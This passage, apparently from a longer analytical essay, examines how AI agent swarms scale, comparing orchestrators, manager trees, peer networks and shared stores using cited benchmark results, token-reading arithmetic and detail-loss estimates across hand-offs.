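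*Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination* provides the best evidence for agents without a leader. In one test, agents looked for 20 contradictions planted in software manuals. One agent found 4.1% of them, 16 agents found 29.4% and 128 agents found 50.9%. The test did not penalize false reports, so larger groups could score higher by guessing more. But guessing is unlikely to explain the whole improvement, because two rival systems scored at most 7% under the same rules. In a test of mathematical proofs, the gains mostly stopped at 16 agents.

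The researchers also made agents miss steps at random. A system with a coordinator lost more than half its score when each agent missed a fifth of its steps. Eight agents without a leader still solved 22% of the proofs when each missed four fifths of its steps, compared with 49% when they missed none. A developer could limit the harm from a coordinator's failure by restarting it from a saved state.

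### The argument that coordination costs remain

Sceptics doubt that either arrangement avoids the cost of passing on information. Their argument runs as follows:

1. An agent can use only a limited amount of text at one time.
2. A large population reads and produces far more than that.
3. An agent that relies on the others' work therefore receives a selection or a summary.
4. Nobody who prepares the summary knows exactly what the recipient will need.

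Some useful information will therefore get lost, or agents will spend more effort looking for it, whether a lead is reading reports or a peer is searching a shared store. Kim and colleagues argue that communication overhead may prevent larger groups from benefiting from specialization, but they treat this as an open question because they tested at most nine agents.

The loss matters only when agents need one another's information. Epoch AI believes most economically relevant tasks split into parts that need little shared context, though it calls the actual proportion of such tasks an open problem.

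Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Silo-Bench*, measured the cost when agents do need one another's information. They divided the data for 30 kinds of computation among 2 to 100 agents. Some tasks, such as finding the largest number, required only a simple combination of results, while others, such as sorting a whole list, could require data from every agent. They defined the cost of coordination as

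cost = 1 − (team's success rate / success rate of one agent with all the data)

With GPT-OSS-120B, two agents succeeded 15 to 49% less often than a single agent, and 50 agents succeeded 80 to 100% less often on the two harder groups of tasks. The stronger DeepSeek-V3.1 succeeded more than 40% of the time on the easiest tasks with 100 agents, but never on the hardest tasks with 50 or more.

An organization with a lead would probably do better than these figures suggest, because a run counted as successful only if every agent gave the complete correct answer, while a company needs the answer in only one place. A short program could also do these computations. But agents often fail to combine information they already have, and better communication would not fix that. On the easiest tasks, DeepSeek's answers scored 88% for partial correctness but only 62% for full success.

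### A thousand workers

Suppose 1,000 workers each write a 500-token report in every round. The table covers only the reading of these reports and of managers' summaries, which are also 500 tokens each.

| Arrangement | Links | Tokens read by the busiest agent | Tokens read by all agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| One orchestrator | 1,000 | 500,000 | 500,000 |
| Tree, ten subordinates per manager | 1,110 | 5,000 | 555,000 |
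| Peers who all read one another | 499,500 | 499,500 | 499.5 million |
| Shared store, ten reports per agent | 1,000 | 5,000 | 5 million |

A single orchestrator would fill half of a one-million-token context window in one round. The tree avoids this with 111 managers: 100 that direct workers, ten that direct those managers, and one at the top. This arrangement increases the total amount of text read by only 11%.

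In a tree of managers, an order from the top passes through three hand-offs to reach a worker, and the report passes through three more on its way back. If each hand-off preserves a given detail 95% of the time, its chance of surviving all six is 0.95⁶, or about 74%. With one orchestrator there are only two hand-offs, and the chance is 90%. The 95% is an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it. At 99% per hand-off, the tree preserves 94% of details, and at 80% it preserves 26%. If managers notice and repair half of the losses, 95% becomes 97.5% and the tree preserves 86%, but the repairs require extra messages.

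Trees handle growth well by this measure. A million workers would need 111,111 managers, each still reading 5,000 tokens. An order and its report would cross 12 hand-offs, twice as many as with a thousand workers, and 54% of details would survive.

However, the top manager of the 1,000 workers reads 5,000 tokens condensed from 500,000, or 1% of what the workers wrote. For a million workers, the share is 0.001%. Managers who shorten reports tenfold at every level may keep most details that somebody asked for. They are much more likely to drop a detail whose importance nobody foresaw, such as company B's June year-end.

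An agent that reads ten reports from a shared store of 1,000 also sees 1% of them. A search ranking selects those reports instead of a chain of managers, and the quality of that ranking matters a great deal. In *Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination*, the ranking favours messages that other agents have cited. Without this feature, the accuracy of eight agents on web research fell from 60.0% to 40.8%. Unlike a summary, a store keeps overlooked reports available. A tree can do the same if its managers can look up the workers' original files, as Cursor's planners can.

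### Why the turn-growth curve does not settle the matter

The curve that Kim and colleagues fitted to small teams gives a much bleaker forecast. For 1,000 agents it predicts

T = 2.72 × (1,000.5)^1.724 ≈ 400,000 turns

That is about 400 turns per agent for a task that a single agent completes in about seven. The curve comes from teams of at most four agents, so it is not a good guide to teams of 1,000.

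The fitted curve, under which doubling the number of agents would multiply the turns by 3.3, fails for workers who do not talk to one another, and Cursor's swarms show why. Each worker in Lin's design reports only to a planner, so adding a worker adds one task and one report but gives the existing workers nothing more to read. The number of messages therefore grows roughly in proportion to the number of tasks, plus some for the planners. Lin reports that the swarm's token output also grew in proportion to its size.

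But token output doesn't measure useful work. Cursor's earlier swarm produced duplicate components and tens of thousands of merge conflicts, so some of the coordination overhead had moved from messages into the code. In Anthropic's game experiment, agents merged a smaller share of proposed changes as swarms grew from 10 to 80 agents, and the drop was steepest with the two oldest models.

The curve can also fail when agents do communicate. In *Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination*, a single agent averaged 304 turns on web research, while eight agents sharing a store averaged 205 each. Together the eight took 5.4 times as many turns as the single agent, whereas the curve predicts about 15 times as many. They saved turns by using what others had already found. Coordination overhead therefore depends on how much an extra agent makes the others read or redo, which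 the number of agents alone does not determine.

### What could lower the costs

Developers set up most agent teams with written instructions. Epoch AI predicted in August 2025 that models would instead learn, by trial and error, to create copies of themselves and coordinate with them, and expected major announcements within a year or two. Moonshot's trained orchestrator, released five months later, partly fits this prediction, though its workers did not learn. *The Collaboration Gap* (2025) argues that real situations vary too much for fixed communication protocols, and that few benchmarks test long collaborations in which each agent sees only part of the situation. Training could teach agents what to report and when to ask, but there would still be a limit to how much each agent can read.

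**Sharing internal states.** When a model reads a text, it computes long lists of numbers for every token. One copy could send these numbers to another. The second copy would then not need to process the text itself, and the numbers might preserve distinctions that a summary loses. Patel predicts "approximately no miscommunication, ever again". Kim and colleagues agree that such methods could change how costs grow, but did not test any.

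Sharing internal states directly would lose less information than putting them into words, but a lead that receives the full internal states of 1,000 workers would still have to pick out the few that matter. Patel suggests in a footnote that agents may do better with a narrow channel, because it forces the sender to turn information into an insight. Direct sharing is easiest between copies of one model, because different models compute different numbers for the same text, but those copies are also the most likely to make the same mistakes.

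A manager with a one-million-token window could fit 1,000 reports of 500 tokens each in half of it. Two levels of such managers could direct a million workers, and an order and its report would cross only four hand-offs in total. If each hand-off preserves 95% of details, about 81% would survive all four. But models use information less reliably as their windows fill, so the top manager could still miss important details despite the flatter hierarchy.

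### Conflict between organizations

The tests of agent swarms leave out several of the main causes of friction. Soldiers use that word for the delays, misunderstandings and accidents that make simple plans hard to carry out, and companies have the same problem.

Most of the measurements involve no opponent. A bug, for example, stays the same while agents search for it. Anthropic's experiment with a lying source comes closer, but the source was a script that gave false information at a fixed rate. A real opponent would choose its lies and imitate sources that the agents trust. It could also exploit the agents' similarity, since a trick that works on one copy will probably work on many. In another Anthropic experiment, agents played a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player can gain by betraying the others but all lose if everyone does. Although the agents could talk to one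 another, they settled on the same strategy and all betrayed one another at the same moment.

Communication in these tests is also mostly reliable. In the dropout experiment, agents disappeared, but the shared store kept working and nobody altered its contents. An attacker would target the store or the upper levels of a hierarchy. In the tree of 1,000 workers, losing one manager just below the top cuts off 100 workers.

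Software agents can often run a test and learn within minutes whether their work is right. A general or a chief executive may wait months for a result and never learn what another decision would have achieved. Mistakes in software are also easier to undo. Lin's swarm could tolerate broken code because other agents soon repaired it, but a general can't undo a missile strike on the wrong target.

Shulman considers a war between a society of copies and a society of self-interested individuals. He suggests that the copies might accept a retaliatory strike that destroyed 90% of them, because new copies could replace the dead. This argument covers willingness to take losses, but not whether the copies' orders would arrive or still make sense when they did.

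AI copies would escape some human sources of friction. An organization could save a worker's state while the worker is rested and alert, as Shulman proposes for emulations, and would not need years to train each new recruit. Other sources of friction, such as delay, ambiguity and limited attention, do not depend on human nature. Copies may also waste effort in new ways. Anthropic observes that passing on context takes agents about as much effort as acting on it, while people may spend a long time in meetings before they start. Sometimes two agents may do less work by both doing a job than by agreeing on who should do it. Such duplication is acceptable for a web search but could be disastrous for a military strike.

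How far AI populations could outgrow human organizations depends partly on how much of the friction in those organizations comes from people's motives and how much from limited information. Copies of a model with a shared goal would avoid much of the friction from motives, but perhaps little of the friction from limited information. Researchers could learn more by giving people and agents the same large project with the same restrictions on messages. CooperBench made this kind of comparison with teams of two, and the people did far better than the 2025 agents.
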